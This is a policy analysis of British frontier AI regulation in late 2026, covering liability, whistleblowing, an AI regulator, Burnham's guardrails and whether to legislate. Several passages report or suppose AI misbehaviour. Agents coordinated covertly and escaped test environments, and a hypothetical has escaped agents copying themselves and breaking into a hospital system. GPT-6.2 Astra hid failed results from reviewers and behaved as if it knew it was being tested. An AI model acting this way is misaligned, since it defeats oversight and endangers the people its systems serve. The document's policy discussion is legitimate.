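A person harmed by AI can often make a claim against the business that used it but not against the company that trained the model. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, said in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers had "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, and that responsibility should fall on those best able to prevent harm. Parliament could make some of the contract terms that pass on this liability unenforceable, or let victims sue the developer directly. The courts would apply either rule, so neither would need a regulator.

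Victims would still have to show who was at fault. One company may have trained the model, another may have adapted it and a third may have built it into an app, and the victim will have none of their records. Parliament could require the companies to disclose those records. A developer also could not fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth. Operators of nuclear plants have to carry insurance for this reason, but insurers would struggle to price cover for AI disasters that have never happened.

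The last gap concerns people who learn of a danger through their work for a developer. British law already protects workers who report crimes, breaches of legal duties or dangers to health and safety. A researcher who believes that a new model is learning to avoid supervision may not know whether this protection applies, because the company may not be breaking any law and nobody has been hurt. There is also no frontier AI regulator to which the researcher could report the concern. In October, the Business Committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns.

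Parliament could specifically protect warnings about dangerous models, override contracts that forbid such warnings and name an official who may receive secret technical information. This would mainly help staff in Britain. An engineer in San Francisco could warn British officials, but she would probably have to rely on American law if her employer dismissed her.

### Five approaches and a duty to prevent harm

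The Business Committee does not expect any one kind of law to be enough. It suggests combining five approaches: specific laws on known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing AI, and an international convention.

Digital rights would help people whom an AI system had treated unfairly. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard, for example, that employers' systems had flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Criminal penalties might deter people from using AI to hurt others, at least where British police could arrest them. Neither would prevent an accident in a developer's laboratory, so preventing one would depend mostly on specific rules and the general duty.

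Parliament imposed a similar duty in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to protect their workers so far as is reasonably practicable, even from hazards that no regulation mentions. An employer accused of breaking this duty must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Inspectors can forbid an activity that risks serious injury, even if no one has been hurt yet.

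A duty on AI developers could work in much the same way. Suppose specific rules required a company to isolate its test systems and keep records, but whoever wrote them had not foreseen the kind of message board that OpenAI's agents used to coordinate in July. Under the general duty, a court could still ask whether the company should have noticed the agents' messages and stopped them. Following the specific rules would count in the company's favour but would not settle the question. It would make sense for the company to bear the burden of proof, as employers do under the 1974 Act, because it would hold nearly all the evidence.

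Developers could fairly complain that such a duty was too vague to follow. Employers have decades of guidance and court decisions to follow, but AI developers still disagree about how to test and control their models. Courts might treat the leading companies' usual practice as reasonable, which would be a poor standard if they were all making the same mistake. A regulator could publish guidance, and Parliament could begin with a short list of severe harms. The duty would also need the specific rules on access and reporting, because without them officials might discover a breach only after a disaster.

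The committee accepts that each approach has limits on its own. It wants the government to publish a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together. The strategy would be especially useful to developers that might soon also have duties under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

### Should the Institute become the regulator?

Someone would have to exercise these powers. The Institute has the expertise, and ControlAI, which drafted Sobel's bill, has proposed turning the Institute into an independent regulator that could set and enforce safety standards. Alternatively, a separate regulator could make the legal decisions while the Institute continues to test models.

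The main argument for a separate regulator is that companies may be less open with officials who can punish them. Engineers can now show the Institute an unfinished safeguard and ask how to improve it. They might stop if doing so could lead to a fine. The Business Committee wants to protect this voluntary cooperation and the Institute's ability to attract talent. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) says the Institute was already on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. A separate regulator could also investigate the Institute itself, which would have been useful after the accident in the Institute's own tests in July.

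Britain separates these roles in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why an accident happened but does not assign blame, and the Civil Aviation Authority enforces the rules. Pilots can speak more freely to an investigator who cannot take away their licences.

Separating the roles would be harder in AI because a decision to stop a model would depend on test results. If the Institute gave the regulator every result, companies would soon treat the two bodies as one. If it shared none, the regulator would have to repeat the tests itself. It would struggle to find the staff and would probably try to hire some of the Institute's. The two bodies might also lose time in an emergency while they agreed on the facts.

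A small separate regulator that used the Institute's laboratories would avoid most of this duplication. It would need lawyers, investigators and enough engineers to question the Institute's conclusions. The Institute would have to tell the regulator about any result that exceeded a legal limit, but could keep lesser problems between itself and the developer. Companies would be somewhat more guarded than now, but would know in advance which results could lead to action.

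Either arrangement would need strict rules on conflicts of interest. In her letter to Narayan, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, who wrote the 2025 AI plan, was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while continuing to chair ARIA, a public agency that funds research.

### An accident under present and proposed rules

Suppose a Californian developer is testing an unreleased model in March 2027. On Monday night several agents escape, copy the model to rented servers in Slough and Frankfurt, and break into a company that manages appointments for hospitals in Leeds. The developer notices on Tuesday morning. On Wednesday the hospitals lose access to their appointments.

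| What happens | Under present arrangements | If Parliament closed the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday: the developer discovers the escape | It may tell the Institute but has no British duty to do so | It must report at once and hand over the agents' records |
| Tuesday: copies are running in Slough | If officials find out, they can ask the data centre to close the accounts | A regulator can order the data centre to close them |
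| Wednesday: the hospitals lose their appointments | The hospitals and the NCSC may not know what attacked them | They already know what to look for |
| April: the developer wants to sell the model in Britain | It can go ahead | It must first show that it has fixed the problem |
| Later: patients seek compensation for delayed treatment | They would probably have to sue the hospital or the appointments company | They could also sue the developer |

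The warning on Tuesday would be the most valuable change, because it would let the appointments company disconnect its systems before the agents did more damage. If an engineer had noticed in February that the test environment was insecure and could safely have told a British official, whistleblowing might have helped even earlier.

Organisations can limit the damage without such a law if they prepare well. When attackers used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions on 27 November, staff followed a rehearsed plan and took services offline. Three days later, Burnham said there was no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data, according to the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026). But preparation like this helps only once someone notices the attack.

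The committee's proposals would not solve everything in this example. British officials would need German help to shut down the copy in Frankfurt. If the developer had no staff or customers in Britain, it could ignore the duty to report, and the government could do little more than ban its products. The duty would also be useless if the developer failed to notice the escape, so good containment and monitoring would matter more than any action afterwards.

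### The government's reply

The government's reply is due by about 18 January 2027 but may come sooner. Ministers took 40 days to answer the same committee's June report on investment, as the committee recorded in *Investing in the UK economy* (2026).

On 23 September, before the committee reported, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The closest thing to a reply to the report came on 30 November, when Burnham proposed four principles for AI, including rapid reporting of incidents and independent checks on developers. Byrne told him that they echoed many of the principles in the committee's report.

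## 30 November 2026: the Prime Minister's four guardrails and the claim to lead

On 30 November, Burnham proposed four principles in response to a letter the Institute had sent him the day before. He was giving evidence to the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of Commons select committees, including Byrne. He read out two passages from the letter and published it that afternoon. In it, de Zoete and Burnikell warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that people's ability to supervise those models might not keep up.

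### The Institute's letter

The directors were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. A model that can write code and run experiments helps its developer produce a better model sooner, which then helps produce the next one. Each round leaves people less time to look for faults. If people also do less of the work, they will know less about why the new model behaves as it does.

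*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives two figures that suggest this has begun. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic estimated that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

These figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much it speeds up their research. The evaluation group METR came closer to measuring speed when it studied Anthropic's internal data. In a letter to Byrne on 4 December, Pip White, Anthropic's head in the UK and Ireland, wrote that METR had found the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" seen between March 2024 and October 2025 (White, 2026). METR attributed most of the increase to AI, with substantial uncertainty. If that is right, Anthropic would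 have progressed at less than one and a half times the old rate without AI's help.

The Institute also had evidence about supervision. Developers increasingly use one model to check another's work, because agents produce far more than people can read. Faisal reports that when the Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra review transcripts, the model missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also read the chain of thought, a model's written reasoning. Perhaps the reasoning made some violations look justified. Astra also hid failed results from reviewers, and in 85% of runs it suspected that someone was examining it. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

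De Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that there were "no known methods" for making a model reliably do what its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be enough for much more capable systems. They concluded, without giving a date or probability, that AI might improve too quickly for people to supervise and control it if development continued as it was. They described themselves as "highly uncertain" about this, and about whether AI could ever build better AI without people.

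Burnham went further than the Institute. After reading out the passage on recursive self-improvement, he added that the prospect seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months", according to Byrne's transcript. Those words were Burnham's own, although The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes them to the letter. He also called the moment a dangerous tipping point. The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic support his view that AI is doing more of the research, but they don't show that the companies are close to removing people from it.

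The uncertainty is not a good reason to delay the less burdensome precautions. Prompt accident reports and outside checks on developers would be useful even if recursive self-improvement never happened, because agents had already escaped from test environments that summer.

### The four guardrails

Burnham had discussed the risks with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. Sunak's Downing Street meeting with the same three men in 2023 led to the creation of the Institute, according to The Star. Burnham told MPs that even some people in the industry now thought governments had to intervene.

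He wants other governments to agree on four guardrails, which appear in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- Control: AI does what people want, and they can tell when something is going wrong and intervene.
- Transparency: developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent verification: outside experts can check how well developers are managing the risks. Burnham told the committee that these experts might work inside the laboratories.
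- AI for good: the technology serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second and third guardrails would be the easiest to turn into law, because officials can check whether a report arrived on time or a company let an inspector in. The first is more of an aim. The Institute had just told Burnham that nobody knew how to make a model reliably do what its developers intend, so a government could commit to this guardrail in good faith and still be unable to guarantee it.

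Burnham's fourth guardrail, that developers should concentrate their models "in the hands of good actors", is controversial because a company that publishes an open-weight model cannot control who downloads it. Taken literally, the guardrail would rule out publishing the most dangerous open-weight models, which would mainly affect Chinese developers. The government's announcement did not address this.

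Burnham also created an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. It could settle the disagreements between departments that were holding up policy in October, but it gives ministers no new power over developers.

The recent Budget provided £500 million, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The new money has to cover frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement did not specify how much the Institute would get, or over how many years. Even a tenth of the £500 million would equal about three-quarters of the Institute's current annual budget.

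### What the announcement makes binding

None of this requires a developer to do anything. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the Institute, so they can still decline both. He did not announce a British law to put the guardrails into effect.

The only legislation in the announcement was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours and extend the rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Apart from the clause on AI that ministers added in October, the bill's duties fall on the likely victims of an attack. Even after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, the government promised only to review whether the bill should cover government services.

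The request for transparency could achieve little by itself, as Anthropic's reply to the committee showed four days after the announcement. Byrne had asked the company to justify the redactions in METR's report. White replied that Anthropic could not give the committee the missing material because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

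The concern about helping rivals is reasonable, since publishing a way to speed up AI research could worsen the problem METR was investigating. But that concern is a weaker reason to withhold the material from officials who could read it securely. A law could give a regulator the right to read the material without making it public.

### From Miami to Manchester

Burnham hopes to turn the guardrails into an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China, the EU and most other large economies. Britain takes over the presidency from the United States when the G20's leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. The leaders meet again in Manchester in November 2027.

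The Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the Miami meeting. Governments will not have to adopt the standards, but they could still be more useful than the guardrails if they are precise. Governments can easily agree to "report incidents quickly", but a standard could specify whether a company must report an agent that left its test environment for two minutes and did no damage. It could also set out how to test a model for signs that it would resist correction, so that results from London and Tokyo were comparable.

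The Compact would probably not be legally binding. The G20 has no court or inspectors, and its leaders normally issue joint declarations that each country carries out as it sees fit. A promise to require incident reports would therefore affect a company only once its own government had made the rule.

Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until November 2027. If the Institute's February estimate still holds, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete will grow about fivefold between the Miami and Manchester summits. An early agreement on one subject, such as incident reports, may be more useful than a complete text at the end of the year.

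### The King's principles and a warning from MI6

On 4 December, in the same week, the Ditchley Foundation published another set of principles, the Dumfries House Principles. The foundation is a charity that organises private discussions on international affairs. The principles came out of talks that began in September, when the King invited leaders of the AI industry to Dumfries House in Scotland, and that the foundation then continued confidentially. The King held a reception at Buckingham Palace on the day they were published.

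The ten principles call for AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and for people always to be in control, because "the stakes are ultimate", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). They also mention possible existential risks, fulfilling work and the environment. Contributors included staff of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.

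The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says that the principles are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation. George Osborne, the former Chancellor who now works for OpenAI, welcomed them and said that safety should set the pace of progress. But most of these companies had already made more specific promises at Seoul, so the King helped Burnham more by bringing the companies together than by adding to their promises.

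Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, warned the Doha Forum in Qatar on 5 December of "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI and told countries to prepare for a period of broad cyber disruption, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* (2026). MI6 is tracking the risk that rogue actors will use AI to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, or to attack the cryptography that protects the world economy, according to Inquisitr's *MI6 chief Blaise Metreweli warns of 'potentially catastrophic risks' from AI* (2026). She supported the plan for a global agreement through the G20.

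Metreweli's speech matters mainly because of who gave it, since intelligence chiefs seldom speak in public and can rarely publish their evidence. Burnham had told MPs that organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined, which pointed the same way. Some of the increase may come from victims recognising AI more easily or blaming it more readily.

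### Britain's lead in testing

Ministers often say that Britain leads the world in AI safety. They could mean that it has the best testers, brings other countries together, has the best laws or is home to the leading companies, and Britain's position is very different on each.

The claim to lead is most convincing for testing. The AI Security Institute describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. It has also produced results and software that other governments can use, such as the Zero Energy test and Inspect, which are stronger evidence than its size. In June 2026 it released more of its evaluation software.

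Other governments also want to work with the Institute. The Institute records that it deepened its partnership with Australia's institute in May 2026 and that Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI in June. Burnham has now offered the Institute's expertise to other countries more widely.

The Institute's main rival is the American centre, CAISI, which has the advantage of being in the same country as most of the developers. The Institute may have the stronger public record, but after the interruption in September it can't be sure that it will see the next model first, or that it will see it at all.

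### Convening, and what the summits achieved

Britain also has a good record of bringing governments together. It held the first in the series of AI summits, at Bletchley, and persuaded the United States and China to sign the same declaration. Taylor writes that the Institute keeps Britain in touch with both countries. Before Bletchley, the Ditchley Foundation worked with Berkeley to hold a preparatory discussion that included Chinese participants.

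Two lasting projects came out of that period. One is the international network of AI institutes, founded by nine countries and the EU. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with the United States as chair, and Britain now chairs it. Its members have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare methods, which is valuable because differences in setup can make a model look safer in one laboratory than in another. But China, one of the two countries that matter most, was not a founding member, so it is not committed to what the network agrees on how to test models.

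The other is the International AI Safety Report, a review of evidence led by Yoshua Bengio. Governments agreed to it at Bletchley, and the Institute provides its secretariat. For the first full edition, in January 2025, 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of an advisory panel. A second edition followed in February 2026. The report has given governments a shared account of the risks without recommending policies, which makes it easier for those that disagree about regulation to support it.

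The summits have produced less on safety over time. Bletchley led to a declaration on catastrophic risks, and Seoul to commitments by 16 companies. In Paris, Britain refused to sign the final text, partly because the text contained too little on security. The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, concentrated on spreading the benefits of AI. None of the four created a duty that a government could enforce against a developer.

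Still, Britain may have helped to shape regulation elsewhere through the summits, despite passing none itself. Companies agreed at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and California later passed a law requiring large developers to do so. Lawmakers can more easily require what companies have already agreed to do, because the companies can hardly argue that it is impossible. However, American legislators also had their own reasons to act.

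### Laws and companies

Britain does not lead in AI law. The EU's AI Act already covers much of Burnham's four guardrails, and California also requires incident reports. Unless ministers use the new cyber clause broadly, the British government will be asking other countries to adopt rules that Britain itself lacks.

Britain does not lead in companies either. Google DeepMind is based in London and does some of the world's most important research, but it belongs to an American company. None of the 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments was British. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Associated Press that the United States and China led in AI and that Britain was "a voice", ABC News reported.

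DeepMind does give Britain some advantages. Ministers can talk to its leaders easily, and the Institute can recruit people who have trained frontier models. Parliament would also have a company to regulate at home. But decisions about Google's largest investments and model releases remain subject to an American parent company and American law.

### Can a country lead without its own rules?

Some people think that a mid-sized country can lead best by measuring AI's dangers and bringing others together to discuss them. Britain cannot outspend the United States or China, and its market is much smaller than the EU's, so companies have less reason to adapt their products to British law. But good measurements are useful everywhere, because countries that disagree about how much danger to accept can still use the same test. Countries with different speed limits can likewise measure speed the same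 way.

Rogoyski argues that Britain's position outside the contest between the two leading powers helps it bring people together. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) adds that other middle powers increasingly see a need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so. Together they could share the cost of testing and refuse to buy any model whose developer would not allow testing. Ten countries threatening to refuse would put more pressure on a developer than one would.

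Burnham made a modest version of this argument, telling MPs that Britain had no monopoly on wisdom and that its role in the G20 was to bring countries together. This position is realistic and may make other governments more willing to listen.

The argument against Britain's claim to lead is that a government has little authority when it asks others to adopt rules it has not tried. Suppose Brazil wanted to require independent verification after the Manchester summit. Its officials could ask the EU for a legal text, the procedure for requesting access and an account of companies' objections. Britain could give them excellent advice on how to test a model, but not on what to do when a developer refuses, because it has no legal procedure for that.

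Anthropic's reply to Byrne adds to this problem. If Parliament cannot see the full evidence on how quickly AI is speeding up AI research, other governments may wonder what Britain means by transparency.

Each side is right about part of the Compact. Britain can write a good test for dangerous cyber skills without a law, and the Institute's experience gives it authority on that subject. Britain has much less authority on incident reports and independent verification, because those depend on what happens when a company refuses to cooperate. The EU is a better model for reporting and verification, although the AI Office has yet to show how well it can use its new powers.

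### What the United States, China and the EU might accept

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain could lead the search for an agreement through the G20, but needs the United States and China to take part. When the United States boycotted the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, the other members adopted a declaration without it. But an AI agreement without the United States would leave out the country where most of the leading developers are based.

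The Trump administration is more receptive to the subject than it was in Paris. Burnham noted that "guardrails" was Trump's own word, and six American companies have promised Washington that they will hire outside auditors. Some of the industry wants to go further, and White points out that Amodei has called for AI safety legislation with a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. But American officials told the United Nations in 2025 that they rejected centralised international control of AI, and they have not wanted even British testers to see new models before American agencies do. So they are more likely to accept common standards that the United States applies itself than foreign inspections.

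China has signed general statements, including those at Bletchley and in Paris. But it has also proposed its own international AI organisation, based in Shanghai, so it may not want Britain to define the rules. It could probably accept the principle of human control. It would have more trouble with the fourth guardrail, because its developers compete partly by publishing their models. It would also have more trouble accepting independent experts inside its laboratories if they came from countries allied to the United States.

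The EU should be the easiest to persuade on substance, since its law already contains much of what Burnham wants. It is more likely to worry that the Compact will be too weak. If the G20 agreed to voluntary incident reporting, developers might argue that the EU should relax its binding requirements. The EU would probably want the text to state that countries can adopt stricter rules.

The most realistic agreement would build on these positions by having each government check the developers in its own country with shared tests and quickly warn the others about serious incidents. If agents escaped from a laboratory in California and copied themselves to servers in Frankfurt, the US government could tell the German government what to look for without revealing how the model worked. China and the United States could exchange such warnings even if neither admitted the other's inspectors.

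Such an agreement would depend on trusting each country to be honest about its own companies. Governments might trust each other about accidents, because a country whose computers are under attack benefits from a warning and may warn others in turn. They would be far less trusting about limits on training, where a country that cheated could gain a lasting advantage, so they would need a way to check on each other, such as the experimental chips that record training runs.

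## December 2026: should Britain legislate before others do?

On 6 December, six days after Burnham called for independent checks on AI developers, his Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued against making them compulsory. According to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026), Reynolds warned on the BBC that Britain might pass a law and find it had "lost access to the frontier models". He said that no single country could pass such a law on its own, and that having rules and nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Liam Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

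California, a single American state, already has a law on frontier developers, so Reynolds presumably meant that Britain could not make such a law work alone. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that his reason was that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China.

His warning is in tension with a bill his own government is taking through Parliament. In October, ministers added a clause on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. As Smith reads it, the clause would let them make developers test their models and punish those that refused. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The clause is narrower than the law Reynolds rejected, because it would cover only developers whose models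 are used by essential services. But if compulsory testing drives developers away, the clause could too.

Reynolds's warning could mean that British customers would get new products late or not at all, or that the Institute would no longer see models before their release. Either can happen without the other. In the spring, Anthropic let the Institute test Mythos Preview while limiting which businesses could use it. A developer could also sell a model throughout Britain without letting the Institute examine it first.

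### Would British customers lose out?

The best evidence on customers comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) that Smith cited against the clause. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI's researchers checked whether each model was released later in the EU and the UK than in the United States, or never released there, and used public sources to judge why.

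Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. The researchers counted 68 cases and tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. Smith was therefore right to blame regulation for most of the delays, but the main obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data. Products that handle images, audio or live video seem to have had more trouble than text-only products.

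GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed the release of frontier AI in Europe. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) highlighted the same finding. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period studied, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The GovAI study therefore can't show how developers respond when a regulator can demand a model.

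It does show that the delays rarely affected the best models. British customers never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while the model was top of the index. European businesses could build products on it from the same day as American businesses, so the delay mainly affected people who wanted to use it on Anthropic's website.

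Anthropic eventually launched that product in the EU, and delays have generally become less common. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in either market. GovAI suggests that the companies had built better compliance teams and that regulators had clarified how data protection law applied to language models.

The study relies on public statements, and a company that is short of computing power may prefer to blame regulation, which researchers would struggle to detect. The study also leaves out Chinese developers and smaller American ones. John Lidiard, who co-wrote it, told Euronews that EU and UK policymakers should take account of the risk that regulation will delay access to the latest models. That warning is fair, but the study gives little reason to fear that Britain would lose the leading models altogether.

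### When would a company leave?

A company that cared only about profit would stop selling in Britain if:

**cost of complying > British profit + losses elsewhere caused by leaving**

The losses elsewhere could be large. A bank with offices in London and New York might want the same AI system in both, and would switch to a competitor's system if one office could not have it.

No developer's British profit is available for this formula, so the figures below are assumptions. They describe the imaginary Californian company that had to file papers in Brussels and Sacramento, with revenue of $2 billion, and a start-up with revenue of $100 million. Each company earns 4% of its revenue in Britain and keeps 40% of that as profit. A testing law would require each to spend $5 million a year on staff, lawyers and computing. Each launches two models a year, waits 30 days for British testers to finish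 with each model, and earns no British profit during those 60 days.

| | Large company | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| British revenue | $80 million | $4 million |
| British profit | $32 million | $1.6 million |
| Staff, lawyers and computing | $5 million | $5 million |
| Profit lost while waiting | $5.3 million | $0.3 million |
| Total cost of complying | $10.3 million | $5.3 million |
| Decision | Stays | Leaves, unless that would cost it more than $3.7 million elsewhere |

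The large company stays even if leaving would cost it nothing in other countries. The assumption about waiting is also pessimistic, because most customers would keep paying for the previous model. The start-up leaves because staff and lawyers cost a small business as much as a large one. This is a good reason to exempt small developers from a law, or at least to give them much lighter duties.

Waiting could cost more than the table shows. The policy writer Dean W. Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that developers make their money in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up, and that every week of delay shortens that period. Ball was writing about American restrictions, but a British delay would have a similar effect. Even so, the large company would leave only if waiting cost it more than about 84% of its British profit. Ball also argues that the boom in data centres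 depends on a worldwide market for American AI, which gives the companies a reason not to abandon countries lightly.

The formula is too simple in some ways. If a developer expected other countries to copy a British law, it might leave Britain to discourage them, even if leaving lost it money. If the White House told it not to comply, obeying the British law could put its American business at risk, and no British profit would make up for that. On the other hand, the formula should count only the costs that the British law adds, and a developer that already evaluates a model and writes up the results for the EU could reuse much of that work.

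Companies can also sell most of their models in Britain and hold back a minor one that would earn too little to justify the trouble. This would explain why the best models reached Britain on time. It may also help explain why Meta, which has given many of its models away, delayed or withheld about 15% of its releases in the UK and 26% in the EU, the highest rates of the four companies.

### Would the Institute lose its early access?

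Constantin writes, citing *The Guardian*, that officials fear the Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator. They have some reason to worry, because a developer can refuse the Institute access without losing British customers. The profit that keeps a company in the British market therefore gives it no reason to grant access voluntarily.

Oliver Ritchie, a Labour supporter who has studied British AI policy at GovAI, gives the fullest reply in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. He calls this a serious concern but thinks that keeping the Institute separate from the regulator, with strict limits on what they share, would deal with it. He points out that companies already trust the Institute not to pass confidential information to Ofcom or the competition authority. But neither body decides whether a frontier model may go on sale,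 and companies would have more to fear from a regulator that did.

The interruption in the autumn is the best evidence so far, and it does not support Reynolds. The Institute lost its access because the White House intervened, at a time when Britain had no law on frontier AI. GovAI concluded that American national security concerns might now hinder European access to frontier models more than regulation does. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) had noted in July that Britain expected its close relationship with Washington to guarantee access to new technology, but by September it was clear that the relationship did not.

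That does not prove a law would be harmless, because the Trump administration might object to compulsory testing as it did to British online safety rules. The EU will provide better evidence. Its AI Office has been able to demand access since August, but four months is too short to tell whether developers have become less open with it.

The companies' statements suggest that they could accept compulsory testing. In 2023 OpenAI called for governments to license powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Ritchie reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that if so much depended on individual companies changing their own rules, it was "a giant flashing sign" that the law should regulate them. Anthropic's chief executive has since called for legislation too. Most of the leading developers also signed the EU's Code of Practice.

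But none of them has promised to accept a British law. A company may support US federal regulation, whose details it can influence and which all its competitors must follow, and still resent a separate British test.

Byrne's point about the British market helps with part of this problem. If developers could not sell untested models in Britain, those that wanted British customers would have a reason to hand their models over. Such a ban would not help with a model that is not on sale in Britain, such as Mythos 5.1 in September.

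### Can British law reach foreign developers?

Reynolds's point about the United States and China also concerns what a law could achieve. Ritchie accepts that Britain has little power over American and Chinese companies, but replies that governments often regulate products designed abroad. For example, they require seatbelts in every car sold, as well as regulating how people drive.

Legislating before other countries works when the harm comes from using the product itself. If a chatbot can too easily be drawn into sexual conversations with children, Parliament can keep it off the British market and protect British children even if the United States allows it. But a virus that someone in another country designs with an AI model would spread to Britain even if the model was not sold there.

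Some people go further and argue that banning such a model would leave Britain worse off, because British scientists might need it to find a treatment. Ritchie's answer depends on whether attack or defence is easier. Early access is very valuable if a model finds software flaws that defenders can fix quickly. But if making a deadly virus is much easier than stopping one, access may not help defenders enough, and it could also help an attacker in Britain.

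A British law would therefore be good at keeping unsafe products away from customers but much less effective against a catastrophe that began abroad. The case for a frontier AI law rests largely on preventing catastrophes, so its supporters should not promise too much. A law requiring testing could still give the government months of warning before criminals obtained a dangerous capability, which would be valuable wherever an attack began.

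### Would the rules go out of date?

An Act could partly avoid the problem that worried Sunak in 2023 by letting ministers update the tests and thresholds through regulations. But rules that ministers can easily change are harder for companies to plan around.

GovAI's findings suggest that unclear rules can cause as much delay as strict ones. Data protection law was not written with large language models in mind, and developers did not know how regulators would apply it to them. GovAI thinks the EU had more delays partly because its regulators took longer to explain this. A short law that said exactly which models the Institute could test, and how long it could take, might cause fewer delays than an old law applied to technology it was not written for. The new cyber clause could likewise cause delays if ministers pass it and then take a long time to write the regulations that developers need.

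### Would small companies pay for it?

Labour's 2024 promise covered only a "handful of companies", so a law that kept to it would not directly affect an ordinary British start-up. Ritchie argues that it could even save smaller businesses money. A law requiring models to resist jailbreaks could make the developer responsible for fixing the problem once, instead of placing that duty on thousands of businesses that use the model and have neither the knowledge nor the access to fix it.

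The argument works only if Parliament keeps the law narrow. Smith notes that under the cyber clause, models built on open-weight ones could also count as critical suppliers. A small British company that adapted a free model for use in power stations might then be responsible for a system that a much larger company trained. A threshold based on computing power would exclude most such companies. If Parliament added a minimum revenue requirement, as California does for its heavier duties, the law would also exclude a well-funded new laboratory with few customers.

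### Could Britain rely on foreign laws?

If a developer makes a model safer to satisfy the European Commission, it will probably sell the same version in Britain, so British customers would benefit at no cost to the British government. The Tony Blair Institute thinks Britain and the EU have complementary strengths and should work together more closely. Its paper *Exploring EU-UK Collaboration on AI* points to Britain's skill at evaluating models and its experience in auditing, insurance and finance, which could support a business in checking AI systems for others.

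This is a sensible way to avoid duplicating work. Parliament could, for example, accept a safety report written for the EU and ask only for anything the report leaves out. But it leaves Britain dependent on laws it cannot influence, some of which the Trump administration wants to override.

### When would voluntary testing fail?

Ritchie thinks voluntary testing may work well in good times and then fail when Britain needs it most. Companies now get a free and useful service from the Institute. He notes that even its published evaluation of Mythos covered the model's new abilities as much as its risks, and a company can use a result like that as advertising.

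He expects this to change as models become more dangerous. Suppose the Institute tells a company that its model can help people break into hospital computers, and the company releases it anyway. If someone then uses the model to attack a hospital, the victims could use the warning as evidence that the company was negligent. A lawyer might therefore advise the company not to let the Institute test the model. A duty to submit models for testing would take away that choice, and the company's competitors would face the same risk.

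The best reply is that no developer has yet publicly stopped cooperating. Developers have continued to hand over models after embarrassing results, and the serious interruption in 2026 came from Washington. But the British government does not say who has refused the Institute. Passing a law is also much easier while companies are cooperating than after one has stopped.

### Should a law come before or after an agreement?

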